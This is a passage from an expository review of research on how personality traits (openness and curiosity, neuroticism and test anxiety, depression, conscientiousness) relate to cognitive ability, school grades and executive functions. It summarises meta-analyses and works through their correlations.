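| General mental ability | 8,479 | .23 | .18 to .28 |
| Fluid ability | 25,367 | .18 | .15 to .20 |
| Working memory capacity | 5,921 | .15 | .10 to .20 |
| Working memory updating | 1,084 | .08 | −.03 to .18 |
| Inhibition | 2,895 | .04 | −.01 to .09 |
| Shifting | 1,727 | .01 | −.05 to .07 |

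The bottom three rows cover executive functions, the basic mental controls people use to direct their thinking. Updating means replacing old information in memory with new, inhibition means suppressing distractions or automatic responses, and shifting means switching between tasks.

Intellectual curiosity is more strongly linked to knowledge than to fluid ability, as Cattell's theory predicts, and the difference is too large to attribute to chance. On a scale like IQ, curious people score about 8 points higher than incurious people in knowledge and about 5 points higher in fluid ability. The difference is much larger for typical intellectual engagement alone, which correlates .35 with knowledge and .12 with fluid ability. Schweitzer and colleagues think reading may explain this, but they caution that these two correlations come from only 13 and 11 results, and that some of the knowledge scores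 combined many tests.

These numbers also count against the idea that openness affects knowledge only through fluid ability. Even if fluid ability and knowledge correlated at .70, the formula would give a correlation of .18 × .70 = .13 between curiosity and knowledge, half of the actual .26. Fluid ability could still explain part of the link, but not all of it. The same calculation rules out the idea that curiosity and knowledge are linked only because high fluid ability increases both.

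Small studies tended to report larger correlations, but adjusting for this changed the averages only slightly, from .18 to .16 for fluid ability and from .26 to .28 for knowledge. The distribution of significant results gave no sign that researchers had reanalysed their data until they found a significant result. Correlations still differ a good deal between studies, and 95% of true correlations should fall between −.01 and .35 for fluid ability and between .08 and .43 for knowledge.

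The team found no clear change in the link between curiosity and knowledge with average age, though one might expect a stronger link in older samples if curiosity builds knowledge over many years. The correlation with knowledge has also fallen by about .06 per decade of publication, perhaps because journals have become more willing to publish small effects. Curiosity correlated .10 with deductive reasoning and .19 with inductive reasoning. Stanek and Ones found the opposite order for openness, using sequential reasoning tests that should resemble the deductive ones. Neither order is well established, because the deductive estimate for curiosity comes from five results, three of them from one test.

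### Do curious people just try harder?

Openness is more strongly linked to knowledge than to fluid ability, which suggests that the link doesn't simply reflect effort on the test. People who enjoy puzzles may try harder on an ability test, and effort can help them persist with a matrix problem, but it can't supply the meaning of an unfamiliar word. If effort explained the link, the link should be stronger for fluid ability.

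Curious people score barely higher on tests of inhibition and shifting, which suggests that they don't simply try harder at everything. This evidence is less persuasive, because most studies measured each function with a single narrow task. Schweitzer and colleagues also point out that these tasks may be too dull to engage someone who likes difficult problems. Time limits, which are common in fluid ability tests, could also put people who prefer to think at length at a disadvantage.

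Bardach and colleagues tracked people's eye movements during the test. Gaze patterns accounted for 36% of the variance in scores, so successful test-takers looked at the problems differently, but gaze had no detectable relation to openness or any other broad trait. They cite earlier work by Gonthier and Roulin, in which people high in typical intellectual engagement more often reported working out an answer before checking the options. With only 182 people, the eye-tracking study could have missed a small effect of this kind.

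### Which comes first?

All the correlations so far compare people at one point in time. To find out whether curiosity builds ability, researchers need to measure both, then test ability again later to see whether the people who were more curious at the start gained more.

*How Openness Enriches the Environment* (Trapp and Ziegler, 2019) traces the enrichment hypothesis to a study of children. Three-year-olds who explored more and engaged more with other people had higher cognitive ability at age 11. That fits the hypothesis, but it may also be that brighter toddlers explore more.

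Trapp and Ziegler tested whether openness leads people to read more, an early step in the process, with 3,263 German adults. Openness in 2012 predicted how often people read books in 2015, with a standardized effect of .16 after allowing for how much they already read. Reading in 2012 didn't predict openness in 2014 (.03). These two results aren't fully comparable, because the 2012 openness items were about learning and ideas, while the 2014 scale had only three items, on art, imagination and new ideas. The study also didn't measure whether the extra reading increased anyone's ability. Trapp and Ziegler had expected openness to matter more after people lost their jobs and had more freedom in how they spent their time, but they found no such effect.

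Scherrer and colleagues measured knowledge, figural reasoning (as a measure of fluid ability) and need for cognition in 341 German students in grades 7 to 9, at the beginning and end of a school year. Need for cognition at the start predicted gains in fluid ability (a standardized effect of .38), and fluid ability at the start predicted gains in need for cognition (.22). Neither predicted gains in knowledge, and neither did their interaction, although it should have if their effects multiply.

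This is nearly the reverse of what Cattell's theory predicts, and it fits both the enrichment and the success hypotheses of the OFCI model. But the effect of .38 describes small differences in how much students gained. Their fluid ability at the start and end of the year correlated .94, after allowing for measurement error, and their knowledge correlated .92. Each testing session lasted about five hours and had no bearing on grades, so students who enjoyed thinking may have kept up their effort better the second time. The students all attended Germany's highest school track, and nearly half were in classes for the gifted.

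Earlier studies are inconclusive. Scherrer and colleagues found eight longitudinal studies of young people that measured fluid ability, knowledge and at least one trait such as openness, interest or need for cognition. They cite five null results and two positive ones for the effect of such traits on later knowledge, and four null results and two positive ones for the effect on later fluid ability. Fluid ability mostly didn't predict changes in the traits either, although in two studies it predicted growth in one form of achievement motivation. Most of the studies that tested whether fluid ability predicts gains in knowledge found that it does, so this part of investment theory, which doesn't involve personality, has the best support.

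Seven of the eight studies came from Germany and one from China, and they followed people for six months to six years. If curiosity affects ability slowly, or mostly before school age, these studies would miss much of the effect. So far, there is only limited evidence that curiosity increases ability or that ability increases curiosity.

### Self-rated intelligence and the pleasure of success

Questionnaire items about ability could also account for some of the link. The intellect scale that Willoughby and colleagues used includes "I think quickly" and "I can handle a lot of information".

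Their reaction-time results suggest that such self-ratings are informative. Students with high intellect scores responded faster when they compared two numbers or two tones. After the team controlled for ability test scores, intellect explained about 3% more of the variance in speed on the tone task and less than 1% more on the number task. Four intellect items still predicted speed on the tone task, and three of those were claims about ability. Only "I think quickly" predicted speed on both tasks. The team concludes that people may know something about their own mental speed that a short ability test misses. If so, an intellect score is partly a measure of ability.

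Intellect correlates .26 with general mental ability, and self-rated ability probably can't explain the whole correlation. If items about ability were responsible for most of it, questionnaires with few such items should show a lower correlation. Need for cognition questionnaires mostly ask what people enjoy or prefer, yet their correlation is .28.

But people tend to enjoy what they are good at, so someone who usually solves difficult problems has good reason to say that thinking is fun. *Yes, I Can* (2024) reports that people with a high need for cognition expect to do better on demanding tasks and do perform slightly better. This result is consistent both with success leading to enjoyment and with enjoyment leading to practice.

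The earlier calculation shows that success in reasoning alone can't explain the stronger link with knowledge. Success in school or conversation might, because a knowledgeable person finds new material easier and more interesting. In Scherrer and colleagues' study, students who knew more at the start gained more in need for cognition, but this effect disappeared once the team controlled for fluid ability. Curiosity and knowledge may well increase each other, in which case there is no single answer to which came first.

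### Openness as exploration

Colin DeYoung's Cybernetic Big Five theory treats a person as a goal-seeking system, somewhat like a thermostat, that compares its current state with a goal and acts to close the gap. In this theory, traits are lasting differences in how people do this, and openness is the tendency to explore information, which helps when familiar methods stop working. People can explore through logical and causal reasoning, called intellect, or through perception and imagination, called experiencing.

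In this theory, intellect and reasoning ability both serve to find logical patterns, so they could correlate even if neither increased the other. The theory also explains why the two aspects differ. Stanek and Ones use it to explain why experiencing is somewhat related to performance on creative tests but almost unrelated to reasoning. Experiencing and its facets correlate .17 on average with originality and .14 with the ability to produce words quickly.

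Willoughby and colleagues tested the theory more directly with their reaction-time tasks. In the tone task, students heard two tones and reported whether the second was higher or lower. The decision was harder when the pitches were close together, and the second tone was harder to perceive when it was quiet. The number task varied the distance between the numbers and their contrast against the screen. According to the theory, intellect should help most with difficult decisions, and experiencing should help most with difficult perception.

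Experiencing made no clear difference to how well students coped with either kind of difficulty in either task, so the prediction for it failed. The prediction for intellect seemed to have some support in the pitch task. Students one standard deviation higher in intellect answered about 50 milliseconds faster when the pitches were closest, compared with 28 milliseconds faster when they were furthest apart. The number task showed no significant effect of this kind.

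However, reaction times also varied more between students on the hard pitches, with a standard deviation of 269 milliseconds compared with 152 on the easy ones. Dividing the intellect effect by the standard deviation for each condition gives a correlation of about −.18 in both, so intellect predicted reaction time about equally well on hard and easy pitches.

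## Neuroticism: how anxiety may take up attention during a test

Neuroticism as a whole has only a very small negative correlation with general mental ability, but some of its facets have larger ones. Stanek and Ones give these estimates:

| Trait | Samples | People | Corrected ρ | 80% credibility interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuroticism as a whole | 571 | 403,087 | −.08 | −.20 to .04 |
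| Anxiety | 128 | 55,681 | −.07 | −.31 to .17 |
| Depression | 49 | 21,439 | −.18 | −.32 to −.04 |
| Test anxiety | 42 | 9,293 | −.20 | −.48 to .07 |

Anxiety here means a general tendency to worry and feel tense. Depression means a tendency toward low mood, not a diagnosis. Test anxiety is worry about failing an exam or other assessment, or about the consequences of failing. If the measures had no error, people one standard deviation above the mean on test anxiety would score an average of 6 IQ points lower than people one standard deviation below it. For general anxiety, the gap would be about 2 points.

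The average correlation between test anxiety and ability is a poor guide to any particular study. If the true correlations follow a bell-shaped curve, nearly one setting in five would have a positive correlation.

Test anxiety could in principle explain neuroticism's whole correlation with ability. If neuroticism lowered scores only by making people anxious about tests, its correlation with ability would equal its correlation with test anxiety multiplied by the correlation between test anxiety and ability, which is −.20. A correlation of .40 between neuroticism and test anxiety would then produce the −.08 in the table.

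Psychologists disagree about why test-anxious people score lower. According to the interference account, anxiety stops them from performing as well as they could. According to the deficit account, people who know less or reason less well become anxious because they expect to do badly. As *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects in Cognitive Ability Testing* explains, how to interpret a score depends on which account is right. The test underestimates anxious people's ability if anxiety interferes, but measures it accurately if the deficit account is right.

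### Attentional control theory

The most detailed account of how anxiety interferes with performance is attentional control theory, which Eysenck, Derakshan and colleagues (2007) set out in *Anxiety and Cognitive Performance*. It extends a 1992 theory in which worry causes most of the interference.

Suppose an anxious student is working on a number series in an important test. Part of her attention goes to the threat of failing. She thinks about the time left, the people who have already finished, and what her parents will say. These thoughts take up some of the working memory she needs to hold the numbers in mind while she tries out rules.

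Eysenck and colleagues explain this with two systems of attention. The goal-directed system keeps attention on what a person is trying to do, while the stimulus-driven system responds to anything striking or alarming. Anxiety weakens the first and strengthens the second. This would be useful in real danger, because someone who concentrates on one thing may miss a threat elsewhere. The theory therefore predicts that anxious people will be easier to distract even when nothing threatening is present.

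This loss of control should mainly affect how well people ignore distractions and switch between tasks, because both depend on directing attention. Updating memory depends more on storage, so anxiety should affect it less.

Anxiety also gives people a reason to try harder, since doing well would remove the threat. An anxious student may reread the question, check her answer twice or say the numbers under her breath. If she has enough time and energy, she will get as many answers right as a calm student but will work longer or harder for them. Eysenck and colleagues distinguish effectiveness, the quality of the answers, from efficiency, which is that quality relative to the time and effort spent. Anxiety should lower efficiency first, and effectiveness only when the student has no time or energy left to compensate.

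Several predictions follow:

- Anxious people should become slower before they become less accurate.
- The harm should grow as a task demands more working memory.
- Threatening distractions should do more harm than neutral ones.
- Rewards should improve anxious people's performance less, because they are already making an extra effort.
- Anxiety should help when stimulus-driven attention leads to the right answer, as in spotting an angry face in a neutral crowd.

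If the theory is right, anxiety should on average be weakly linked to scores on ordinary ability tests, and the link should vary with a test's difficulty and time limit. The correlation of −.07 and its wide interval fit this, but they are only weak evidence for this theory over others.

### Lasting trait and passing state

Trait anxiety is how readily someone becomes anxious in general, and state anxiety is how anxious they are at the moment. Test anxiety is a lasting tendency like trait anxiety, but it is specific to tests.

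Attentional control theory is mainly about trait anxiety in people without a clinical disorder. A later version, *A neurocognitive account of attentional control theory* (Eysenck, Moser and colleagues, 2023), also aims to explain how trait anxiety affects performance. But the proposed mechanism depends on state anxiety, which is how anxious a person feels at the time, because worry uses up working memory only while a person is worrying. Eysenck and colleagues treat state anxiety as the result of both trait anxiety and the stress of the situation. Anxiety should therefore impair the performance of a person with high trait anxiety less in a relaxed setting than in an exam.

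Most studies in this field group people by their scores on a trait questionnaire and then compare their performance. *Relationships between Anxiety, Attention, and Reading Comprehension in Children* points out that the anxious people in such studies may have a lasting difference in attention, or may just be more likely to feel anxious during the experiment. The pooled correlations with ability are ambiguous in the same way, because a trait questionnaire doesn't record how someone felt while taking the ability test.

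### Laboratory tests

In a common task in this research, people move letters along the alphabet, so that "BH + 4" becomes "FL". In two studies that Eysenck and colleagues review, anxiety harmed performance most when people had to move four letters many places. In another experiment, people solved addition problems while remembering either two or six letters. Those anxious about mathematics did worse only when remembering six.

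A 2005 experiment tested which part of working memory anxiety affects. People did a demanding visual task together with one of several secondary tasks. Trait anxiety lowered performance on the main task when the secondary task required executive control, but not when it required only short-term storage of words or images. This supports the claim that anxiety affects executive control more than storage.

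The evidence on effort is less consistent. In two experiments, paying people for good performance helped those low in anxiety but generally not those high in it. Anxious readers looked back at earlier text more often and understood the text as well as other readers did. When the display prevented them from looking back, they murmured the words instead. But heart and circulation measures usually show no extra effort in anxious people during the task itself, when, according to the theory, they are compensating.

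Eysenck and colleagues count 31 comparisons in which anxiety significantly impaired inhibition. This count is weak evidence because it gives no average effect and journals are more likely to publish significant results. The theory's creators also chose and interpreted the studies.

*A meta-analysis of the relationship between anxiety and attentional control* is a stronger test, and its results all match the theory. It pooled 58 studies with 8,292 people and was registered in advance. People high in anxiety scored 0.58 standard deviations worse on attentional control than people low in anxiety. The deficit appeared in efficiency but not effectiveness, and in inhibition and shifting but not updating. It was larger on tasks with a heavy mental load.

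The effect size of 0.58 is a poor estimate of how much anxiety affects an ordinary test score. Some of the studies used questionnaires about attention, and anxious people may judge their own concentration harshly. In Stanek and Ones's pooled data, anxiety has a corrected correlation of −.09 with working memory capacity, which implies a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between people one standard deviation above and below the mean on anxiety. However, the two numbers measure different abilities, and studies that compare very anxious people with very calm ones will also find larger gaps.

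Eye-movement experiments give a cleaner example of slowing without extra errors. In the antisaccade task, a cue appears on one side of a screen and people have to inhibit the reflex to look at it and look the other way instead. *Anxiety, Inhibition, Efficiency, and Effectiveness* reports two experiments in which anxious people took longer to look away correctly, especially from threatening cues, but made no more errors. When the task was to look at the cue, anxiety made no difference. However, *Worry is associated with inefficient functional activity and connectivity in prefrontal and cingulate cortices* notes that anxious people are not always slower in such studies.

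Moran's 2016 meta-analysis of anxiety and working memory covered 177 samples and 22,061 people. Spalding and Nicholls (2021), in *Towards understanding the impacts of anxiety on attention*, report that it found consistent effects on verbal and spatial working memory but none on purely visual working memory, which they say may be due to a shortage of studies. Moran's result conflicts slightly with attentional control theory, which predicts that anxiety impairs memory storage less than attention. The conflict may not be serious, because many working-memory tasks also require people to ignore distractions.

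### Small studies and flexible predictions

*The relations between personality, components of executive functions, and intelligence in children* (Johann and Karbach, 2021) measured neuroticism rather than anxiety in 155 German children and 91 young adults. Higher neuroticism was associated with lower fluid ability in the children but not in the adults. Neither group showed a clear link between neuroticism and working memory, inhibition or shifting. This is only weak evidence against attentional control theory, because the study scored the executive tasks by accuracy alone. If anxious people were slower but equally accurate, the study would not have detected the difference.

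Najström, Almkvist and Lindau gave a full IQ test to 191 healthy Swedish adults for *Personality and cognition across the lifespan* (2026). Neuroticism had no significant link with IQ once they controlled for age, sex, education and two other traits. But the analysis of younger adults included only 78 people, far too few to detect a correlation of −.08.

Results like these are hard to interpret partly because the theory is flexible. It fits whether or not anxious people make more errors, because anxiety may have overwhelmed their efforts to compensate or they may have compensated successfully. Brain imaging results have the same problem. In one study that Eysenck and colleagues cite, people in an anxious state had more activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex (a region involved in controlling attention) while switching tasks. In another, anxious people had less activity there when threatening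 distractions were common. Eysenck and colleagues treat the increase as compensation and the decrease as weakened control, so both results support the theory.

A fair test of the theory has to measure time and effort as well as accuracy, and researchers have to specify in advance when compensation will fail. *Trait Anxiety, Emotion Regulation, and Metacognitive Beliefs* reports that the theory's advocates now consider a general notion of efficiency too simple and want researchers to use more specific ones. That could make the theory's predictions easier to test, as long as researchers choose which kind of efficiency to measure before they see the results.

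### Experiments that make people anxious

Researchers can also raise anxiety themselves, by telling people that someone will judge their performance, playing unsettling music or giving electric shocks. If they assign people to the anxious condition at random, a difference in performance can't be due to differences in prior ability.

One 2006 experiment combined this method with a trait questionnaire. People did the letter task while also responding to occasional signals, and slower responses meant that the letter task left them less spare capacity. When the experimenters emphasized evaluation, people high in trait anxiety responded more slowly and people low in it responded faster, but anxiety had no effect on how well they did the letter task.

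Pressure can lower scores as well. Theobald, Breitwieser and Brod (2022), in *Test Anxiety Does Not Predict Exam Performance When Knowledge Is Controlled For*, cite several experiments in which instructions designed to create anxiety worsened problem-solving. They also cite evidence that practising the test situation can prevent this drop on tasks that need a lot of working memory.

These manipulations don't always work. Mihaylova, Rey-Mermet and Rothen told one group in an online memory study that they were being evaluated, but this didn't raise their state anxiety, so the study couldn't test how anxiety affects performance. Eysenck and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have seldom manipulated worry itself, even though worry is central to the explanation.

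The experiments provide good evidence that sudden anxiety can disrupt demanding mental work, but less evidence about the correlation between test anxiety and ability. Someone who has dreaded exams for years may have found ways to cope, or may have learned less because of the dread.

### Does anxiety lower scores, or do low scores cause anxiety?

The interference and deficit accounts make different predictions about which tests should have the strongest links with anxiety. If worry uses up working memory, the link should be strongest for tests of working memory and reasoning. It should be weak for vocabulary, because people usually either know a word or don't. These are the corrected correlations from Stanek and Ones:

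| Kind of test | Anxiety | Test anxiety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Induction | −.10 | −.24 |
| Memory span | −.05 | −.23 |
| Working memory capacity | −.09 | −.06 |
| Perceptual speed | .00 | −.08 |
| Vocabulary | −.11 | −.25 |
| General information | −.23 | −.25 |

Test anxiety is linked to a smaller vocabulary about as strongly as to poorer reasoning, and its link with working memory capacity is among the weakest. This pattern fits the deficit account better than the theory that anxiety takes up attention. Anxiety is also almost unrelated to scores on perceptual speed tests, which involve quick, simple comparisons. Under the attention theory, speed should suffer first, but mainly on demanding tasks, and these tests are easy.

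The comparison is limited because the test-anxiety estimate for working memory capacity comes from only four samples, and different people took the different tests. Test anxiety's strongest correlation with any of the speeded tests, −.37 with quick arithmetic, also comes from four samples. It could arise because worry disrupts mental arithmetic or because people who are bad at arithmetic dread it.

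General anxiety and test anxiety also differ in how strongly they correlate with school results. Brumariu, Waslin and colleagues ran seven meta-analyses of anxiety symptoms and anxiety disorders in relation to academic outcomes and found very small effects. Test anxiety, according to Theobald and colleagues, typically correlates between −.20 and −.30 with achievement. The difference could be because anxiety matters most when it occurs during a test. But test-anxiety questionnaires also partly measure how well people expect to do, and those expectations may be accurate.

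*Revisiting the Role of Worries in Explaining the Link Between Test Anxiety and Test Performance* examined several parts of test anxiety separately in students taking mathematics tests. Students who had more thoughts unrelated to the test or less confidence tended to score lower. Worry about the test or about failing had no detectable link with scores, and neither did physical arousal. The result for unrelated thoughts supports the idea that distraction matters, but not that worry is the cause. The result for confidence fits the deficit account, since weaker students have good reason to feel less confident.

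### The medical students

Theobald and colleagues tested the interference account in a real exam. They followed 309 German medical students preparing for their final state exam, which has 230 multiple-choice questions spread over three days. The students practised past exam questions on a digital platform, and the researchers used its records to measure what the students knew. In the last four weeks, the students also took full mock exams.

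If anxiety keeps test-anxious students from using what they know during the real exam, they should do worse in it than their mock results predict. If the deficit account is right, they should already do worse in the mock exams and show no further drop in the real one.

Test anxiety correlated −.27 with performance during the earlier preparation, −.18 with the mock exams and −.20 with the real exam. Mock and real exam scores correlated .74. The standard formula for the effect of anxiety among students with equal mock scores is

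effect = (−.20 − (−.18 × .74)) / (1 − .18²) ≈ −.07

Most of the original −.20 effect disappears once mock scores are taken into account. A standard deviation on the exam was about 16 questions, so students one standard deviation above average in test anxiety got about 3 fewer questions right than students with average anxiety. Compared with students who had average anxiety and the same mock score, they got only about 1 fewer right. The 95% confidence interval for this smaller effect is −.15 to .01, or from about 2 fewer questions to almost no difference. When the team used the earlier preparation as the measure of knowledge instead, the effect was −.01, which also helps answer the objection that students may already have been anxious during the mock exams.

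The study is good evidence that lower knowledge explains most of the link in this exam, but weaker evidence that interference has no effect, since the interval includes a small one. Attentional control theory wouldn't predict much interference here, because students had about four minutes per question, which gave anxious students time to compensate, and had practised the format for months. They were also a selected group with high cognitive ability. Theobald and colleagues found no sign that anxiety did more harm to students with less working memory, but they acknowledge that the selected sample might explain this.

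The questionnaire may also have biased the results toward the deficit account. One of its five items was "I worry whether I have studied enough", and some students may have agreed because they had not studied enough. The team measured test anxiety before the exam, so the study concerns the lasting trait and not how anxious students felt on the day.

Anxiety could also interfere earlier, while students are learning. Students high in test anxiety gained knowledge more slowly over the 72 days of preparation that the team analysed. Anxiety may have disrupted their studying, in which case controlling for knowledge would hide part of the harm. Daily records from 40 of those days give little support to this idea. Feeling tense in the morning didn't predict worse performance that day, but giving fewer correct answers predicted more tension the next morning (a standardized effect of −.04). This direction,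 from performance to tension, fits the deficit account, but the effect is tiny.

An intervention that reduced test anxiety might show whether anxiety lowers scores. Myers, Davis and Chan (2021) had psychology students write about their worries, or read a text meant to help them, just before real exams. Neither method improved scores, which Theobald and colleagues take as support for their view. But neither method reduced anxiety, so the study couldn't test whether calmer students would have scored higher. In the reading experiment, state anxiety correlated −.23 and −.32 with exam scores in the two conditions. Students reported that anxiety after finishing the exam, so some may have felt anxious because they knew it had gone badly.

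The deficit account explains more of the evidence for exams on material that students have studied for months. It is less clear whether this holds for matrix tests, because the problems are new, the time is often short and people have had little practice. According to attentional control theory, anxiety should impair performance most under these conditions.

### Depression and test scores

Depression is linked to lower ability more consistently than anxiety is, and its correlation with ability would be positive in only about one setting in twenty. The corrected correlation is −.25 for quantitative reasoning, −.19 for working memory capacity, −.20 for general information and −.15 for vocabulary.

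*Of Anchors & Sails* suggests several reasons why depression and low cognitive ability may go together. Depression may drain the energy people need for thinking and learning. Low ability may make life harder and so lead to low mood. Harsh conditions, such as malnutrition before birth, may cause both. The book proposes that low mood and reduced mental activity could form a "low-energy survival mode" that helps people get by when resources are scarce.

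The correlations alone can't separate these explanations. Low energy on the day of the test is unlikely to be the only cause, because it wouldn't shrink someone's vocabulary. It should also slow people on simple speeded tasks, but the evidence for that is mixed, with correlations of −.04 for perceptual speed and −.17 for quick arithmetic. Depression could still reduce knowledge by making people read and study less over many years, but researchers would need to measure mood and ability repeatedly to tell this apart from low ability leading to depression.

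## Conscientiousness: better grades but not higher test scores

Conscientious students tend to get better grades than equally able classmates, but they don't score higher on tests of general mental ability, and they score slightly lower on some reasoning tests.

| Outcome | Correlation with conscientiousness |
| --- | --- |
| School grades | .23 |
| Standardized tests in science and mathematics | .11 |
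| General mental ability | .01 |
| Fluid ability as a whole | −.14 |

The correlations with grades and school tests are observed values that Stankov and Lee cite, and the other two are corrected values from *Of Anchors & Sails*. *Conscientiousness and Cognitive Abilities*, a separate meta-analysis of 81 studies, found correlations of .02 with cognitive ability overall and −.06 with both fluid ability and acquired knowledge. The overall figure can be positive while the other two are negative because different studies contribute to each average.

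### The evidence on grades

*A Meta-Analysis of the Five-Factor Model of Personality and Academic Performance* (Poropat, 2009) pooled samples totaling more than 70,000 people for some traits. Academic performance correlated .22 with conscientiousness and .25 with intelligence, which would make the two almost equally good predictors. Stankov and Lee call the figure for intelligence unusually low and unexplained, and they cite other pooled averages of .34 and .54. One likely reason is that most of Poropat's studies came from universities, which admit students partly on ability. Their students therefore vary less in ability than the general population, which lowers the correlation.

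The figure for conscientiousness has changed little in later work. *The Big Five Personality Traits and Academic Performance* (Mammadov, 2022), which covers 413,074 people in 267 samples, also supports the link. In *Revisiting the big five–academic performance association*, Gul-E-Zahra, Dang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 84 studies of university students and held the other four traits constant. Conscientiousness still had a standardized effect of .20, while the effects of the other traits were all between −.07 and .07. The link extends beyond education. *Big five personality traits and performance* (Zell and Lesick, 2022) combined 54 meta-analyses of various kinds of performance and found a correlation of .19 for conscientiousness, the highest of the five traits.

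Because conscientiousness and ability are almost unrelated, controlling for ability barely changes the link with grades. If grades correlate .20 with conscientiousness and .34 with ability, and the two predictors correlate .01, the standardized effect of conscientiousness among equally able students is

(.20 − .34 × .01) / (1 − .01²) ≈ .20

A prediction from ability alone would correlate .34 with grades, and adding conscientiousness would raise the correlation to about .39. Poropat likewise found that the link between conscientiousness and grades was largely independent of intelligence. Among students with the same secondary-school grades, conscientiousness added as much as intelligence to the prediction of university performance. Those earlier grades already reflect much of a student's ability, so this result doesn't show that the two are equally important.

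Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Stankov and Lee describe a dispute between two teams of economists, in which one claimed that personality predicts grades and school achievement well and the other replied that this claim had been "greatly exaggerated". Stankov and Lee side with the sceptics because every Big Five trait predicts achievement less well than ability does. But a predictor weaker than ability can still be useful, particularly if it provides information that ability tests miss.

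The link also creates a problem for studies without a proper ability test. Researchers often use grades or achievement tests as stand-ins for intelligence, and Borghans and colleagues (2016) list 50 papers that use one American military entrance test this way. A study that used grades would find that conscientious people are more "intelligent", when they may only have done more of the homework.

### Months of work and an hour of testing

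A grade reflects a student's typical behaviour over months. Suppose two equally able students take the same course, and one studies 20 minutes longer on each of 150 evenings. By the exam she has put in 50 extra hours. Those hours are of little use on a matrix test, which measures maximal performance by giving both students the same unfamiliar problems and the same time limit.

Something about grades in particular favours conscientious students, which fits this account. Conscientiousness correlates about twice as strongly with grades as with standardized tests in science and mathematics, while openness correlates .17 with both.

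Conscientious students may get better grades for reasons other than learning more. Teachers see who hands work in on time, and some probably reward it. Friedrich and Schütz (2023), in *Predicting School Grades*, cite evidence that girls get better grades than their achievement-test scores predict, and boys get worse ones. Self-discipline explains part of this difference, possibly because disciplined students learn things the tests don't cover, or because teachers like disciplined students.

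If conscientious people simply learned more, they should know more, but the evidence that they do is poor. *Of Anchors & Sails* reports corrected correlations between conscientiousness and knowledge of −.17 for mathematics and −.22 for general science. The correlation for foreign languages is .37, but it comes from only two samples. Perhaps extra work helps students learn the material for their current exams, but they forget much of it afterwards. Or perhaps teachers reward the work itself. Pooled correlations can't distinguish between these explanations.

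### Effort on tests that don't count

Conscientious people may also try harder on a test that has no consequences for them. This should raise the correlation between conscientiousness and test scores, but probably not by much. If conscientiousness correlated .30 with effort on the test, and effort correlated .30 with scores, effort alone would produce a correlation of .30 × .30 = .09.

The actual correlation between conscientiousness and general mental ability is .01. Either effort affects scores less than in this example, or it offsets a slightly negative link between conscientiousness and ability. Effort can't explain the correlation of −.14 with fluid ability, because it would push the correlation up.

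Effort may show up more clearly in scores on easy, repetitive tests. Conscientiousness correlates .25 with number facility (doing simple arithmetic quickly and accurately) across 21 samples and 34,605 people. It correlates .17 with processing speed in general, though that estimate comes from only seven samples. These tests require steady attention more than reasoning. Past practice may also raise scores, so the higher correlations don't prove that conscientious people tried harder on the test.

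If effort had a large influence, the correlation should be higher among volunteers, who vary in how hard they try, than among job applicants, who nearly all want to do well. *Conscientiousness and Cognitive Abilities* found no clear difference between types of sample, though applicants faking their answers could have hidden one.

Effort also affects who ends up in the data. The German students in *Predicting School Grades* had to take the tests but could skip the questionnaire, and only 1,714 of 3,775 answered the items on conscientiousness. Those who answered scored 0.10 standard deviations higher on the intelligence test than those who didn't. The students who skipped the items were probably less conscientious on average, but this can't be checked without their answers. A gap in test scores this small would distort the correlation only slightly.

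### Hard work and tidiness

The near-zero average correlation for conscientiousness may combine opposite correlations for its two aspects, industriousness and orderliness. Excluding Project Talent, which inflates both figures, industriousness correlates .13 with general mental ability, and order (a facet of orderliness) correlates −.03. Both intervals include zero, so the results for general ability only modestly support a split between the aspects.

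The evidence on order is stronger for reasoning. According to *Of Anchors & Sails*, order correlates −.32 with fluid ability (50 samples totalling 43,299 people, far too few to include Project Talent) and −.12 with general sequential reasoning (36 samples). The negative sign looks fairly dependable, but the two estimates differ too much to quote either as the size of the effect. Orderliness as a whole correlates −.17 with vocabulary, so any disadvantage orderly people have isn't confined to new problems.

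Moutafi, Furnham and Crump (2006) found a similar pattern in 2,658 people who took a personality questionnaire and an abstract reasoning test. Order, self-discipline and deliberation (thinking before acting) all correlated negatively with reasoning. Friedrich and Schütz cite a recent meta-analysis in which facets related to organization and order correlated negatively with intelligence, while competence correlated positively. People's sense of their own competence may partly reflect their ability, which makes the positive correlation less informative.

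Self-discipline seems closer to hard work than to tidiness. If it is also negatively linked with reasoning, the distinction between useful effort and fussiness doesn't fully explain why facets of conscientiousness differ in their links with reasoning.

The hard-working side of conscientiousness seems to matter most for school achievement. Stankov and Lee report a study of 15-year-olds in 16 countries that used 15 personality scales together to predict achievement. Achievement motivation had a standardized effect of .20 and persistence .15, compared with .12 for responsibility and .11 for self-control.

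Stanek and Ones suggest that imposing order can get in the way of a more important goal, as when someone cleans their desk before starting an urgent task. This could explain why tidiness doesn't help people achieve much, but it less naturally explains a low score on a matrix test, where there is nothing to tidy. They also mention that able people may need less structure, a version of the compensation hypothesis.

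### Self-control and switching between tasks

Conscientious people eat better, drink less and stick to their plans. Psychologists often assume that they do so by inhibiting impulses.

Fleming, Heintzelman and Bartholow (2016), in *Specifying Associations Between Conscientiousness and Executive Functioning*, tested this with 420 adults aged 21 to 30 in Missouri. Earlier studies had often relied on one or two tasks, or had averaged very different tasks into a single score. Fleming and colleagues used nine tasks, three each for inhibition, working-memory updating and shifting. One inhibition task was the antisaccade task, in which people have to look away from a cue.

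Any single task also measures things unrelated to executive control, such as eyesight or familiarity with keyboards, so the team used a statistical model that extracts what several tasks have in common. One factor captured what all nine tasks shared. A second captured what else the updating tasks shared, and a third did the same for the shifting tasks. The inhibition tasks shared nothing beyond the first factor, so that factor also serves as the measure of inhibition.

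Conscientiousness was related to the shifting factor, but not to the shared factor or the updating factor. In one shifting task, people reported an object's colour on some trials and its shape on others. They were an average of 217 milliseconds slower when the rule changed. More conscientious people slowed down less on such changes.

The null result for inhibition is more secure than the result for shifting. The team predicted it, and at least three earlier studies had also found no link between conscientiousness and inhibition tasks, though a fourth had found a correlation of .14. For shifting, the theory was less definite and the earlier results were mixed. Johann and Karbach later found a positive link between conscientiousness and task switching in young adults but not in children. They scored accuracy rather than speed and measured the adults' conscientiousness with only two items, so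 this is a loose replication at best.

Questionnaires about self-control give very different results from laboratory tasks. Nilsen, Bang and Røysamb (2024), in *Personality traits and self-control*, measured personality in 480 Norwegian military cadets and asked about their self-control nine weeks later. Conscientiousness was positively related to every kind of self-control in the study, even after controlling for the other four traits. Some of this relationship must come from overlap between the questionnaires, since both ask people how well they stay on task.

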